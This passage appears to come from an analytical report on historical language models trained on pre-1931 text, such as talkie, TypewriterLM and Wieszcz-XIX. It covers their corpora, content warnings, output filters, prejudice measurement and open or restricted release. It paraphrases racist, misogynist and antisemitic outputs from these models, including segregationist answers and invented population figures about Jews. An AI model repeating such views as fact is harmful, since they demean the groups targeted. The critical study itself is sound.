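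The mistakes of existing detectors strengthen this argument. They missed forced conversions in a medieval poem but flagged a warning against wearing black to weddings. If a library used such a detector to filter a million books, every later user would be left with its mistakes, and most would never know what had been removed. A filtered collection would still need a warning. *DataComp-LM* acknowledges that harmful text may have got past its extensive lists of banned sites and words.

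These are strong reasons not to delete anything from the published text, but much weaker reasons to publish it without measuring what it contains. The Harvard group's experience supports measuring. Lowry-Duda and colleagues made their labelled version partly because researchers who used the books were all repeating the same cleaning work. People who want to find offensive passages have the same problem, because if the publisher supplies no scores, each developer must build or choose a detector, run it and discover its mistakes alone. A large company can do that, but a history department training a small model may not try.

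The group already trusts users to interpret a predictability score for nearly every paragraph of the books, and it could do the same with a toxicity score.

A reasonable objection to automatic scoring is that Gebru and colleagues wanted creators to reflect on their data, and a program that fills in the answers removes the need to. *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (2022) defends some automation. It adapts CLIP, the model that LAION's makers used to match captions to images, to pick out potentially inappropriate pictures in two large collections, so that people can complete the datasheet with less tedious work. This seems the better approach for a million books, because nobody can reflect usefully on passages they have never seen, and a detector can at least flag some for people to read.

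### Whether the warning reaches the models

Both of the group's 2026 releases repeat Harvard's notices almost word for word. The notices are general enough to fit almost any old library, so the same few sentences now describe both books in 250 languages and Boston newspapers.

The warning also has to reach developers outside the group. Lowry-Duda and colleagues name three models whose developers used the books. TypewriterLM, the 1913 model, was trained almost entirely on them. The developers of talkie, a chatbot with a cut-off of 1930, used both the books and their catalogue data. The developers of K2-V2, a modern reasoning model, used the books as examples of long documents in a later stage of training.

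People who talk to a model of 1913 or 1930 expect old-fashioned opinions, but someone who asks K2-V2 for advice has no reason to suspect that Victorian books influenced the answer. K2-V2's users would therefore learn something from a warning, even though the books are presumably a much smaller part of its training.

The notice can't reach users through the model, because the notice is in the documentation and not in the books. Adding it to the books might not help. When preparing TypewriterLM's training text, Luo and colleagues removed ownership stamps, catalogue numbers and donors' notes that libraries had added, since these could teach the model about the world after 1913. The same cleaning, done thoroughly, would also remove a modern warning.

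They were equally strict in post-training. Each example answer could use only words from the historical passage it was based on, plus common words such as "the" and "this". Harvard's notice would break that rule, if only because it uses the word "sexism", whose present sense dates from the 1960s. A model trained this way is unlikely to warn users in terms they would recognise, so its makers have to put a warning on the download page or beside the chat window.

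Developers can also ignore a warning they have read, and the Pile included PG-19's books despite the warning on them. Harvard has a little more influence over its users. When it released the books in 2025, it required people to accept a noncommercial licence and give their contact details before downloading the text. A warning shown at that step would be harder to miss than one on page 28 of a report. Harvard could also use the contact details to ask users a year later whether they had read the warning and what they had done about offensive passages. Gebru and colleagues describe their experience with product teams that write datasheets, which doesn't show whether the people who receive datasheets read or act on them.

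### What a useful notice would contain

A developer deciding whether to train on Harvard's books needs to know roughly how much hateful text they contain, in which decades and languages, and how reliable any detector of it is. The estimates below assume the same reading speed, wages and chip prices as those for the German Commons, with Celadon as the detector.

| Information | What it would take for Harvard's books |
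|---|---|
| Share of hateful passages in each decade from 1820 to 1920, in five languages | Reading 150,000 passages: 2,500 hours, or about $50,000 |
| How often the detector is wrong in each decade and language | Running the detector on the same passages |
| How often readers disagree | A second reading of every fifth passage: 500 hours, or about $10,000 |
| A score for every paragraph | About 1,160 chip-hours, or $3,500 |
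| Dates for the undated volumes | A search of their title pages, and some checking by hand |

Readers would check 3,000 passages from each decade in each of five languages. These are English, German, French, Italian and Spanish, which together account for 87% of the volumes. If 1% of the passages in a sample were hateful, the true share would very likely be between 0.7% and 1.4%, which is precise enough to reveal large differences between decades. The other languages would need their own readers, who might manage only a few hundred passages in some of them.

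Scoring the paragraphs would take little computing time by the project's standards. Computing bits per byte for the same paragraphs took about 2,000 hours on somewhat slower chips. Celadon would need about 70 hours to score all 83.1 million items from the Boston newspapers, at a cost of roughly $200. That is less than 1% of the $25,000 that Cargnelutti and colleagues estimate for processing the collection on rented machines.

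A score without error rates could do more harm than good, because developers might trust any number Harvard publishes. The notice should give the rates at which the detector flags people who are condemning a slur and misses contempt that contains no insults. It should also give the detector's name and version, so that later users can tell when a score is out of date. The score could go in the labelled books' existing tags, which record each paragraph's language and predictability and which Lowry-Duda and colleagues invite others to extend.

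The most important parts of the notice should be in the data files as well as on the web page. Many developers download a corpus with a few lines of code and combine it with dozens of others, and people who receive the combined data may never visit the original page. A short field in each record could give the text's date, its score and a link to the full notice. Song and colleagues already attach copyright status to every Korean document this way.

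## A public chatbot from 1930: talkie

People who chat with a model trained on Harvard's books see only the warnings its makers choose to show. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) released what they believed was the largest historical model so far and put it on a website where anyone can ask it questions. Some of its answers were racist or contemptuous of women. The makers later added an output filter, but it did not satisfy their critics.

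### How its makers built it

Talkie has 13 billion parameters. Levine and colleagues trained it on 260 billion tokens of English, nearly five times as much text as TypewriterLM had. For copyright reasons, they used only text from before 1931. It comes from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law, and they relied on existing collections such as Harvard's and the Internet Archive's. They kept mainly to English, their native language, because checking old text requires close familiarity with it.

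They also trained a "modern twin", with the same design and amount of computing, on a collection of web pages called FineWeb. Talkie did worse than the twin on standard tests, but leaving out questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap in knowledge. The makers suspect that bad scans explain part of the remaining gap. In their experiments, a model learned only 30% as efficiently from conventional OCR text as from human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

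In post-training, the makers took questions and answers from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias, because ordinary chat data would have taught talkie modern facts, a modern style and a modern idea of how an assistant behaves. They then used direct preference optimisation, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 judging how well talkie followed instructions, and talkie's average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained talkie on selected conversations it had with another version of Claude.

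Claude's involvement reintroduced some modern influence. An earlier, smaller version of talkie answered in lists after this training, like a website. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback inevitably makes talkie's behaviour anachronistic, and they hope to use historical models as judges in future.

### What modern corrections could spoil

Talkie's makers, like TypewriterLM's, want to experiment on a model whose training data doesn't already contain the answers. In one experiment, they measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to talkie. The measured surprise was higher for events after 1930, rose most in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. In another, they gave historical models a few examples of computer programs and prompted them for new ones. The models could write only one-line programs and small variations on the examples.

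Small amounts of later text in the training data can distort such results. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, because its makers' filter for anachronistic documents let some through. This may be one reason why its measured surprise was lower for the 1940s than for the 1950s.

Levine and colleagues also want to know how much of what researchers believe about language models actually reflects web text, since nearly every model has learned from it, directly or through another model. Safety training could interfere with this work. If the makers used modern examples to teach talkie to reject racial segregation, it would also pick up modern words and arguments, and researchers could no longer tell which of its attitudes came from old text.

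However, this is a weak reason to leave the public chatbot uncorrected. The makers offer separate downloads of talkie from before and after post-training. Anyone studying forecasting or programming can use the earlier version, which correcting the chatbot would not change. The chatbot also reflects more than old text, because Claude helped to train it.

### Answers on race and women

In July 2026 three doctoral students, two in history and one in computer science, published some of talkie's answers in *The Archive is Not a Toy* (Polay, Farr and Jack). One user asked whether talkie would let a Black professor teach its child. The reply was no, on the grounds that the contact would harm the child. It added that the races should stay apart and that Black professors should teach only Black students. Another answer described women as intellectually inferior to men. A few examples can't show how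 often talkie answers like this.

In that answer, talkie spoke as a white parent, although the user had not asked it to. The historian Benjamin Breen describes a similar tendency in *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, a Res Obscura newsletter post written just after the release. He asked 70 copies of talkie for their age, profession and home. The people they described were overwhelmingly male, with a surprising number of Londoners, and their professions included physician, journalist and gentleman. Breen, who had volunteered to test talkie for its makers, points out that these are the sort of people who got into print.

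Talkie doesn't reliably answer as if it were 1930 either. When Breen asked 100 copies what year it was, the median answer was around 1860. One copy named James Buchanan as the current US president and predicted that Lincoln would succeed him. Breen thinks the etiquette manuals are partly responsible, because one of them dates from 1859 and they make the chatbot sound more Victorian, although the underlying model has good knowledge of the 1920s. Talkie also has no system prompt, the hidden instructions that developers usually place before a conversation. Duvenaud says in Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* that talkie apparently can't determine its own cut-off date.

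So a visitor can't tell whether the answer about the professor reflects opinion in 1860, when most Black Americans were enslaved, or in 1930, when Howard University had a Black president.

### The "Show it anyway" button

Levine and colleagues devoted two sentences of their announcement to offensive output, explaining that talkie "reflects the culture and values of the texts it was trained on" and can therefore offend people. That wording is more careful than their slogan, "an LM from 1930", because a period's texts don't fully represent its people.

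After the release, they added a filter from Qwen3Guard, a family of safety classifiers made by the Chinese company Alibaba. It checks both the user's messages and talkie's answers. If it flags an answer, the website hides the text behind a warning that it may be inappropriate, with a button marked "Show it anyway". The filter flagged the answer about the Black professor.

The filter suits a research project because it leaves the model unchanged and lets people see the answer if they want to. But anyone who reveals the answer still doesn't learn whose opinion it is or how common it was. Polay and colleagues would prefer a warning that the answer is probably incomplete and at best a narrow view of the past.

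Showing a warning only on flagged answers can also lead people to trust the answers without one. Qwen3Guard may well catch a demand for segregation but miss a polite explanation of why a colony was unfit to govern itself, just as other detectors missed politely worded prejudice in other old texts.

A safety filter also doesn't check facts. *Talkie Is a 'Vintage LLM' Trained on Pre-1930 Data*, written by a cricket fan for Gizmodo, reports that talkie described an 1882 match between England and Australia that never took place. When asked about a famous match that did, talkie got the scores wrong and invented at least one player. The article calls talkie "apparently harmless", but few readers could spot similar inventions about a strike or a lynching.

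The filter covers only the website. Willison (2026) notes that the makers released talkie under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone run and modify the model without the filter. In mid-September 2026, Levine and colleagues' site still featured the April model and their plan to release a larger one that summer.

### What talkie should say

Duvenaud discussed talkie in the Hard Fork podcast episode *Will the rising tide of A.I. adoption lift all boats?* soon after the model's release. Polay and colleagues argue that the makers should have used post-training to reduce the model's bigotry, as developers of ordinary chatbots do. They report that the makers described such corrections as putting their thumb on the scale, and reply that the makers had already done so when they chose the data.

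They are right that talkie never had a neutral starting point. Its makers chose the cut-off year to avoid legal trouble and the language because they speak it, and its manners come from Victorian etiquette books. But further correction wouldn't necessarily make talkie more accurate. If it answered the question about the professor like a polite chatbot of 2026, a student could wrongly conclude that white parents in 1930 seldom objected to Black teachers.

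The makers could instead correct talkie without using any text from after 1930. Many readers of the *Chicago Defender*, a Black newspaper founded in 1905, would have rejected talkie's answer about the professor. Including such newspapers and the writings of suffragists in post-training could teach talkie to report that people disagreed. For research, Breen suggests something similar, such as post-training the same model on records of the Old Bailey to produce a chatbot that talks like witnesses and defendants. He expects this to be cheap.

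It is doubtful, though, how well talkie could answer as a particular person would. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. Many specify who is supposed to be answering. One asks how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, from the viewpoint of Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist writing in 1922. Basu gave the credit to Indians, who had founded a college long before Macaulay intervened. One of the wrong answers, taken from a colonial government report of 1882, credits Macaulay. Both answers come from the period, so a model has to identify which one Basu would have given.

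In one test, Underwood and colleagues checked whether each model gave a real historical answer a higher probability than several wrong ones.

| Model | Filling gaps in old texts | Writing to a brief | Facts and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie before post-training | 39.5% | 24.9% | 44.0% |
| Talkie as a chatbot | 37.4% | 23.8% | 25.1% |
| Talkie's modern twin | 18.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion parameters | 10.8% | 8.8% | 38.0% |

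Talkie did much better than its twin at the first two tasks, but some of that lead may be due to style. Some of the wrong answers are in modern prose, which models trained on the web are more likely to pick. This would explain how Qwen, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, could do worse than random guessing, which would be right at least 12.5% of the time. Talkie's training data may also include some of the texts, because Underwood and colleagues began their selection with Harvard's books. They tested four modern models for memorised passages and found none.

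Even with these possible advantages, talkie chose the real answer only about a quarter of the time when the task was to write to a brief. Visitors to the website see answers that talkie composes itself, and the historical models could not match commercial ones at this. Underwood and colleagues found no model fully convincing. A visitor who asks talkie to reply as a Black teacher in 1925 may therefore get a caricature.

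### How the website should present it

Polay and colleagues worry that casual users will assume everyone in 1930 agreed with talkie's remark about women. They attribute the view largely to the white elite. That is probably too narrow, since many other people held it too, but talkie can't show how many. The slogan also encourages people to ask talkie to predict the future. In one online discussion that Polay and colleagues describe, users repeatedly asked it to predict Hitler's rise.

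An experiment suggests that people do draw conclusions about the past from talkie. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) recruited 240 people in the United States and Britain and randomly assigned about half to talkie and the rest to GPT-5.5, a modern model. They told participants what their assigned model had been trained on and checked that they understood.

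The participants chatted with the model and then tried to predict its views on contested subjects, such as whether a married woman should take a job when her husband could support her. Before and after, they rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how much people at different times valued being kind, honest, nice and good.

| People they rated | Before and after talkie | Before and after GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
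| Those of about 100 years ago | 5.49 → 4.66 | 5.54 → 5.39 |
| Those of about 20 years ago | 5.62 → 5.24 | 5.65 → 5.45 |

Ratings of people today hardly changed in either group. Yakura and colleagues treat the result as a correction, because people tend to imagine that earlier generations were more moral than they were. But the experiment measured whether opinions changed, not whether they became more accurate. Someone's view of working wives is also poor evidence of whether they valued honesty.

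The second row is stranger, because talking to talkie also lowered people's opinion of the early 2000s, a period its training text can barely mention. The drop was larger than the one after talking to GPT-5.5.

Yakura and colleagues warn that conversations with such a model do not establish what people of the time believed. They gave participants access through a moderated interface and explained at the end that the study did not aim to promote historical views. Visitors to a public chatbot can leave without seeing any such explanation. The participants also changed their ratings even though they had been told what talkie had learned from, so a better warning may do little to stop people from generalising.

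Showing several answers to the same question might help more. Breen's 100 copies of talkie disagreed even about the year, but a visitor who gets a single answer can't know that. The website could also let visitors choose a decade and a speaker, although talkie's scores on *Chronologic* suggest it would often imitate that speaker badly. Links to real documents would be safer. Breen, who is enthusiastic about historical models, insists that they can't replace primary sources and hopes the models will give people new ways to explore those sources.

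### What the makers should have collected

Polay and colleagues believe that white, male and elite writers dominate talkie's corpus. This is very likely, but outsiders can't measure it because the makers haven't published a list of the texts they used. On *Hard Fork*, Duvenaud said they wanted to make everything publicly available. In May 2026, talkie's page on the download site Hugging Face offered three models but no dataset.

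Willison hoped the makers would release the text, since its copyright has expired. Other terms may prevent this, such as the noncommercial licence Harvard attached to its books in 2025. A list of titles and dates should be much easier to release. It would show whether the corpus contains the *Chicago Defender*, roughly how many of the books are by women, and how much of the text is from the 1920s.

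Farr, one of the three critics, had raised the subject with Levine and Radford five months before the release. By her account, she asked what the corpus would include and how they would acknowledge its gaps, and they showed only vague interest because they considered these questions outside the project's scope. Two historians, Breen and Mackenzie Cooley, advised the project, so Polay and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the team failed to use its chance to work with historians. But the team could have consulted historians about the chatbot and still neglected Farr's questions about the corpus.

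The critics' demand for "complete foundations" is hard to meet because, as they explain, many people's experiences never reached print, libraries have not digitised much of what did, and most scanned handwriting has no transcription. A developer who waited for a complete archive would never train a historical model. It would be more reasonable to ask developers to add the Black newspapers and women's magazines that libraries have already scanned.

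In replies to readers of Res Obscura, Breen accepts that current historical models depend on easily obtained print, and expects that adding manuscripts and more languages will improve them. One reader objected that only about 20% of the world's population could read in 1900, so no amount of added text would represent everyone. In the United States, most adults could read by then, but far fewer published anything.

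Levine and colleagues think they can expand their corpus to more than a trillion tokens, and they want it to include more languages and perspectives. Growth alone could make minority perspectives less prominent. A newspaper archive of 100 million tokens would be about 0.04% of talkie's present corpus but only 0.01% of a trillion tokens. To give the archive much influence on the model, the developers would have to repeat it many times during training and decide how many repetitions to use.

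## Historical models released for research: Ranke-4B, TypewriterLM and Wieszcz-XIX

Talkie's makers opened their model to the public and added a filter later. The makers of Ranke-4B, TypewriterLM and Wieszcz-XIX see researchers as their main users. They deliberately keep the prejudice of the old texts, but differ on who can have the model and what warnings come with it.

| Model | Training text | Parameters | Access |
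|---|---|---|---|
| Ranke-4B | 80 billion tokens, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946 | 4 billion | Planned for researchers only |
| TypewriterLM | 54 billion tokens of English, 1700–1913 | 7.24 billion | Open to anyone |
| Wieszcz-XIX | 6.7 billion tokens of Polish, 1800–1918 | 47, 107 and 349 million | Open to anyone |

### Ranke-4B and its promised access rules

Researchers at the universities of Zurich and Cologne are developing Ranke-4B. They named it after the historian Leopold von Ranke, who wanted to show the past as it actually was. According to daily.dev, a news site for programmers, it is a family of models with cutoff dates of 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946.

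In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth compare a modern model to a historian who studies the Munich Agreement of 1938 but can't set aside their knowledge of the Holocaust. They want their own models to reproduce a period's moral judgements as well as its beliefs and uncertainties. If post-training taught the 1913 model to condemn colonial rule, a historian could no longer use the model to study how educated people defended that rule. SourcePulse's *history-llms*, a summary of the project's code repository, reports that the team tries to interfere as little as possible with the judgements a model acquires in pretraining, even though these include racism and misogyny.

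Comparing models with different cutoffs could show how attitudes changed, but probably only over long periods. If each later model also learns from the earlier text, the text from 1929 to 1933 adds little to the training data, so even a sharp change in the press during those years might barely affect the model's answers.

Göttlich and his co-authors also report a warning from Ahmad, a participant in a workshop they organised, that gaps in the archives can lead a historical model to reproduce colonial hierarchies.

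The team plans to deal with misuse through a "responsible access framework". According to SourcePulse, this means only researchers will get access. daily.dev reports that the team will publish the training data, the models and the code, and that the framework will cover sensitive content. Both accounts could be true if the team restricts only some versions. But neither explains who would count as a researcher, who would decide, or what users would have to promise. The team was still inviting suggestions for the framework by email.

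By May 2026 the Ranke-4B project had not put the framework into practice. It had released no models or data, and nobody had updated its repository for five months. In June, Luo and colleagues compared TypewriterLM with four other historical models but not with Ranke-4B, although they thank Göttlich for helpful conversations. The omission suggests that outsiders still couldn't get the model. So there is no experience yet to show whether such a framework prevents misuse or whom it would turn away.

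### TypewriterLM: open now, guardrails later

Luo and his co-authors, by contrast, published their model, training text and post-training examples for anyone to download. Most of the training text dates from 1800 to 1900, so the attitudes in the model's output may be older than its cutoff suggests.

The example answers in post-training keep to the words of historical passages, so the researchers needed questions to fit them. Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first thousand examples, and people checked them for knowledge from after the period. The researchers then trained TypewriterLM to write such questions, which gave them another 287,860 examples. They also added 30 longer dialogues, half from catechisms and literary works and half from parliamentary debates of 1853 to 1864, with the politicians' own words as the model's answers.

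Talkie, by contrast, was trained partly on conversations with Claude. But modern taste could still have influenced TypewriterLM, because a modern model ranked the candidate answers by quality. If that model ranked passages that offend nobody today higher, the chatbot would seem milder than the books. Luo and his co-authors measured TypewriterLM's knowledge, reasoning and ability to follow instructions, but not how often it expresses prejudice.

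Later values can also enter through misdated text. An early version of TypewriterLM generated the claim that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 had abolished segregation. The researchers traced this to the journal of the US House of Representatives, which the catalogue dated to 1789, when the series began. The current version did not repeat the answer exactly, but Luo and colleagues warn that leaked values are much harder to detect than leaked facts. A date of 1964 is plainly too late, but an argument for racial equality could come from a congressman of 1964 or an abolitionist of 1850. A historian who used a contaminated model to measure racism in 1913 could underestimate it.

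Göttlich described a more cautious rule for Ranke-4B in iamwil's forum thread *History LLMs* (2025). His team drops documents with doubtful dates and uses the latest date when a document has several possible ones. This could have kept the House journal out if the catalogue also recorded when the series ended.

Luo and his co-authors acknowledge that TypewriterLM reflects only "one possible 1913 worldview" and may produce offensive text. Because more capable historical models could do more harm, they promise safety warnings and guardrails in future public releases, but these won't change the copies people have already downloaded.

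The present model's weakness gives some protection against misuse. In one test, even its best version could give the year and a correct further detail for only 6.2% of the pre-1914 events, so few people would choose it to produce persuasive propaganda. But a student may still not notice that an answer about 1880 is wrong, and may take its prejudice for the general opinion of the time.

### Wieszcz-XIX and the "Jewish question"

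*Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) is the only one of these projects that tried to count prejudiced output. Kocur, an independent researcher in Warsaw, trained three models on Polish text from 1800 to 1918, mostly newspapers and magazines. Training all three took six days on one rented chip and cost about $104. The models only continue text that a user supplies, rather than answering questions.

Kocur gave the two larger models the heading "The Jewish question in Galicia". Galicia was the Austrian province that contained Kraków and Lwów. Both models continued in the style of a newspaper column. The 107-million-parameter model described the Jewish tavern-keeper, a stock figure of the period's antisemitism, as a dangerous enemy who encouraged drunkenness and was unfit for public office. The 349-million-parameter model wrote what looked like a population study, which said that Jews attended school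 in German instead of Polish and put the number of foreign Jews in Galicia at about 700,000. A few lines later, it gave a total of only 82,000 Jews for the whole province.

The second passage could mislead people more easily. It contains no open insult, so a reader might believe its invented figures, and the detectors described earlier often missed this kind of writing.

These samples show that the models can produce antisemitic text in response to a leading prompt, but they give almost no information about how often this happens. One hostile result in one attempt is compatible with any true rate from about 2.5% to 100%, and one result without open hostility is compatible with any rate up to about 97.5%. The samples therefore can't show that the larger model is less hostile than the smaller one. The heading also affected the result, since many Polish articles with such titles were presumably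 hostile to Jews.

A better test would compare hundreds of a model's continuations of varied headings with what real newspapers printed under similar ones. This would show whether the model repeats, exaggerates or softens the prejudice of its sources. Kocur made this kind of comparison for spelling. The largest model used one of two competing spellings in 27% of cases, compared with 33% in real texts outside its training data, a difference that could be due to chance.

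### Counting prejudice after neutral prompts

Kocur also tested the models with prompts from documents that named no nationality, ethnic group or religion. Kocur then used a word list to search the continuations for such groups and read some of the matches in random order.

| Step, for the 349-million-parameter model | Number |
|---|---|
| Continuations of neutral prompts | 2,577 |
| Continuations that name a group | 320 (12.42%) |
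| Of these, read by Kocur | 32 |
| Judged prejudiced | 3 |

Three out of 32 is about 9%, but with so few matches read, the true share could be from about 3% to 24%. If the word list missed nothing, between 4 and 30 of every 1,000 continuations would be prejudiced, with 12 as the best estimate. Reading the other 288 matches at a minute each would take less than five hours and, if the share stayed the same, would narrow the range to about 7–13%.

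The smaller model named a group in 12.77% of its continuations, nearly the same rate as the larger model. Kocur did not read any of those continuations for prejudice, so the study does not show whether a larger model produces more of it.

The rate in ordinary use could well be higher. People who try a historical model are likely to ask it about Jews, empire or women, but Kocur avoided prompts that named a group. The word list also covers only national, ethnic and religious groups, so it would miss a continuation that calls women unfit for university, even though Kocur notes that Polish print of the period contains plenty of misogyny.

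Five current language models then judged 301 continuations that an earlier version of the word list had flagged. All five received written criteria for what counts as prejudice, but the most lenient found it in 6.3% of the continuations (about 19) and the strictest in 39.9% (about 120). Kocur clarified the instructions for four of the judges so that they would stop marking unfinished text as unclear. Their "unclear" verdicts fell from 101 to 27, but no judge's prejudice rate moved by more than 1.7 percentage points. Developers who rely on a single model could therefore report very different results depending on which one they choose.

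Misdated text is a problem here too. Kocur found the word "Hitler" in 331 of the documents collected as pre-1919 text. Removing these and other suspect documents cut the collection by about 2.5%. Without this step, some of what the models learned about Jews would have come from people writing after the Nazis took power.

Kocur recommends against putting the models in a public chat service unless it has an output filter and "visible framing" that shows users what kind of text they are getting. Kocur reasons that the danger depends heavily on the interface, since a researcher who downloads a documented file knows what to expect, while a member of the public may be shown an antisemitic claim without asking for one. The models come with a content warning and terms of use, but like talkie they have an Apache 2.0 licence, so little would stop someone from ignoring the advice.

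### Whose view a historical model gives

On its project page, the Ranke-4B team invites people to imagine interviewing thousands of educated individuals from 1913. The team also cautions that the models do not mirror public opinion, because published text favours educated people and dominant views. In the thread started by iamwil, one user asked what such a broad, generic viewpoint would be evidence of. Another replied that it could show people that opinions they consider obviously correct also depend on the norms of their time. That is a reasonable use in a classroom, but a historian usually needs to know who held an opinion.

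*Chronologic*, the test of historical writing from Underwood and colleagues, also scores what models write in a given role, such as an American fashion writer in the 1870s. A modern model compares each response with real and false answers, and genuine historical answers average 90 points. A separate score measures how hard it is to tell the tested model's prose from authentic writing, where 100 means the two are indistinguishable by this measure.

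| Model | Writing in a given role | Authentic style |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 71.7 | 28.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.0 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5.4, given the wrong role | 54.3 | 26.9 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 53.8 | 88.4 |
| Talkie as a chatbot | 32.9 | 32.1 |
| GPT-4o | 26.0 | 5.7 |

Talkie is the only historical model in these results. It was trained on far more text than TypewriterLM and scored higher on tests of general ability, so there is little reason to expect TypewriterLM to speak for a particular group more convincingly. The researchers' estimate of how scores relate to human preferences implies that readers would choose GPT-5.6's answer over talkie's about 70% of the time.

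For the third row of the table, Underwood and colleagues kept the questions the same but told GPT-5.4 to answer as someone from the wrong background. Its score fell by about 14 points, which shows that the description of the speaker matters, but it kept four-fifths of its original score. Some questions probably contain their own clues about the speaker, but the result also suggests that a model can earn many of its points by sounding plausible for the period. A convincing Victorian tone is therefore weak evidence that an answer represents Quakers, Indian nationalists or factory workers.

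The best modern models also tend to caricature the past. They put "thee" and "thou" into novels where nobody would have said them, and they make female characters too pious. They may well exaggerate prejudice too, so a historian can't rely on a modern chatbot alone to check a historical one.

Even a model with a perfect score would not represent most people of the period. Underwood and his co-authors looked for books by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man, and English books printed in cities such as Bombay and Tokyo, but they acknowledge that published writing mostly reflects elite experience. They say that representing people picked at random from the streets of 1850 would require a very different test.

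The problem is more obvious in the Polish corpus. Nearly four-fifths of its text comes from the digital library of one university in Kraków, and 94% of the scanned documents are issues of periodicals. Many Jews in Galicia spoke and published in Yiddish, which a Polish corpus leaves out. Wieszcz-XIX's output about them is therefore based mainly on what Polish newspapers printed.

### Open release or controlled access

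Openness has already made it possible to find faults in these models. Luo and his co-authors could test talkie for leaked knowledge because anyone can download it. In one earlier run, it correctly dated the start of the New Deal to 1933, three years after its cutoff. Underwood's group could measure the probability talkie assigned to real historical answers, which a chat window doesn't show. Because Kocur published the criteria and all the judges' verdicts, other people can examine why the judges disagreed. People outside the Ranke-4B team couldn't run similar checks on that model because they had no access to it.

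Makers can't monitor a downloaded model or take it back, which is the usual argument for restricting access. For historical models, though, restricting access would prevent less misuse than it seems, because library websites already offer the original hateful texts, as they do the originals of much of the German Commons.

Forgery is a more specific danger, because a model that writes like an old newspaper could help someone invent a source. Wieszcz-XIX keeps to old Polish spelling much better than modern Polish models do, but a forger could correct a modern model's spelling with a simple search and replace. The fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1 also imitates historical English far better than talkie, so forgers could still use fine-tuned modern models if historical ones were restricted.

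Other people could also train a replacement. The computing needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its parameters multiplied by the tokens it processes, so training a model of Ranke-4B's size once through 80 billion tokens would take nearly 70 times as much computing as Kocur's largest model, which cost $67. At the same price per unit of computing, it would cost less than $5,000. Collecting and dating the text is more work, but TypewriterLM's 54 billion tokens are already public.

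Misreading is a more serious risk than misuse. Limiting access to researchers would reduce it, but the makers of an open model can also reduce it by not offering a public chat service. Polay and colleagues observe that talkie's makers promoted it as a way to test whether models can predict events, yet released it without the tools or instructions to make predictions, so people treat it as a toy. Wieszcz-XIX is just as easy to download, but someone would have to turn it into a chatbot before casual users could misread it in the same way.

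A rule that admits only researchers would also need a sensible definition of "researcher". Kocur has no institution or outside funding and might fail a test based on university affiliation. So might a Jewish community archive that wanted to study how the models describe Galicia's Jews. In the forum thread, one defender of restricted access told its critics that historians understand the mistakes of the past better than they do. That may be true of many historians, but engineers and local archivists can find errors that historians miss.

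On this evidence, open release is the better choice for models as small and weak as TypewriterLM and Wieszcz-XIX, as long as their makers measure the prejudice before release. Restricting access makes more sense for a polished chatbot, which a casual user can easily mistake for a witness to the period. The Ranke-4B team could publish the plain pretrained models and a list of their sources, and restrict only the chat versions. It could also run a service that takes a passage and returns the probability that the model for each cutoff date assigns to it. Underwood and his co-authors suggest testing advice from a 1910 conduct book in a similar way, to see where and when it would have seemed normal, but they say no model they tested is accurate enough for this yet.
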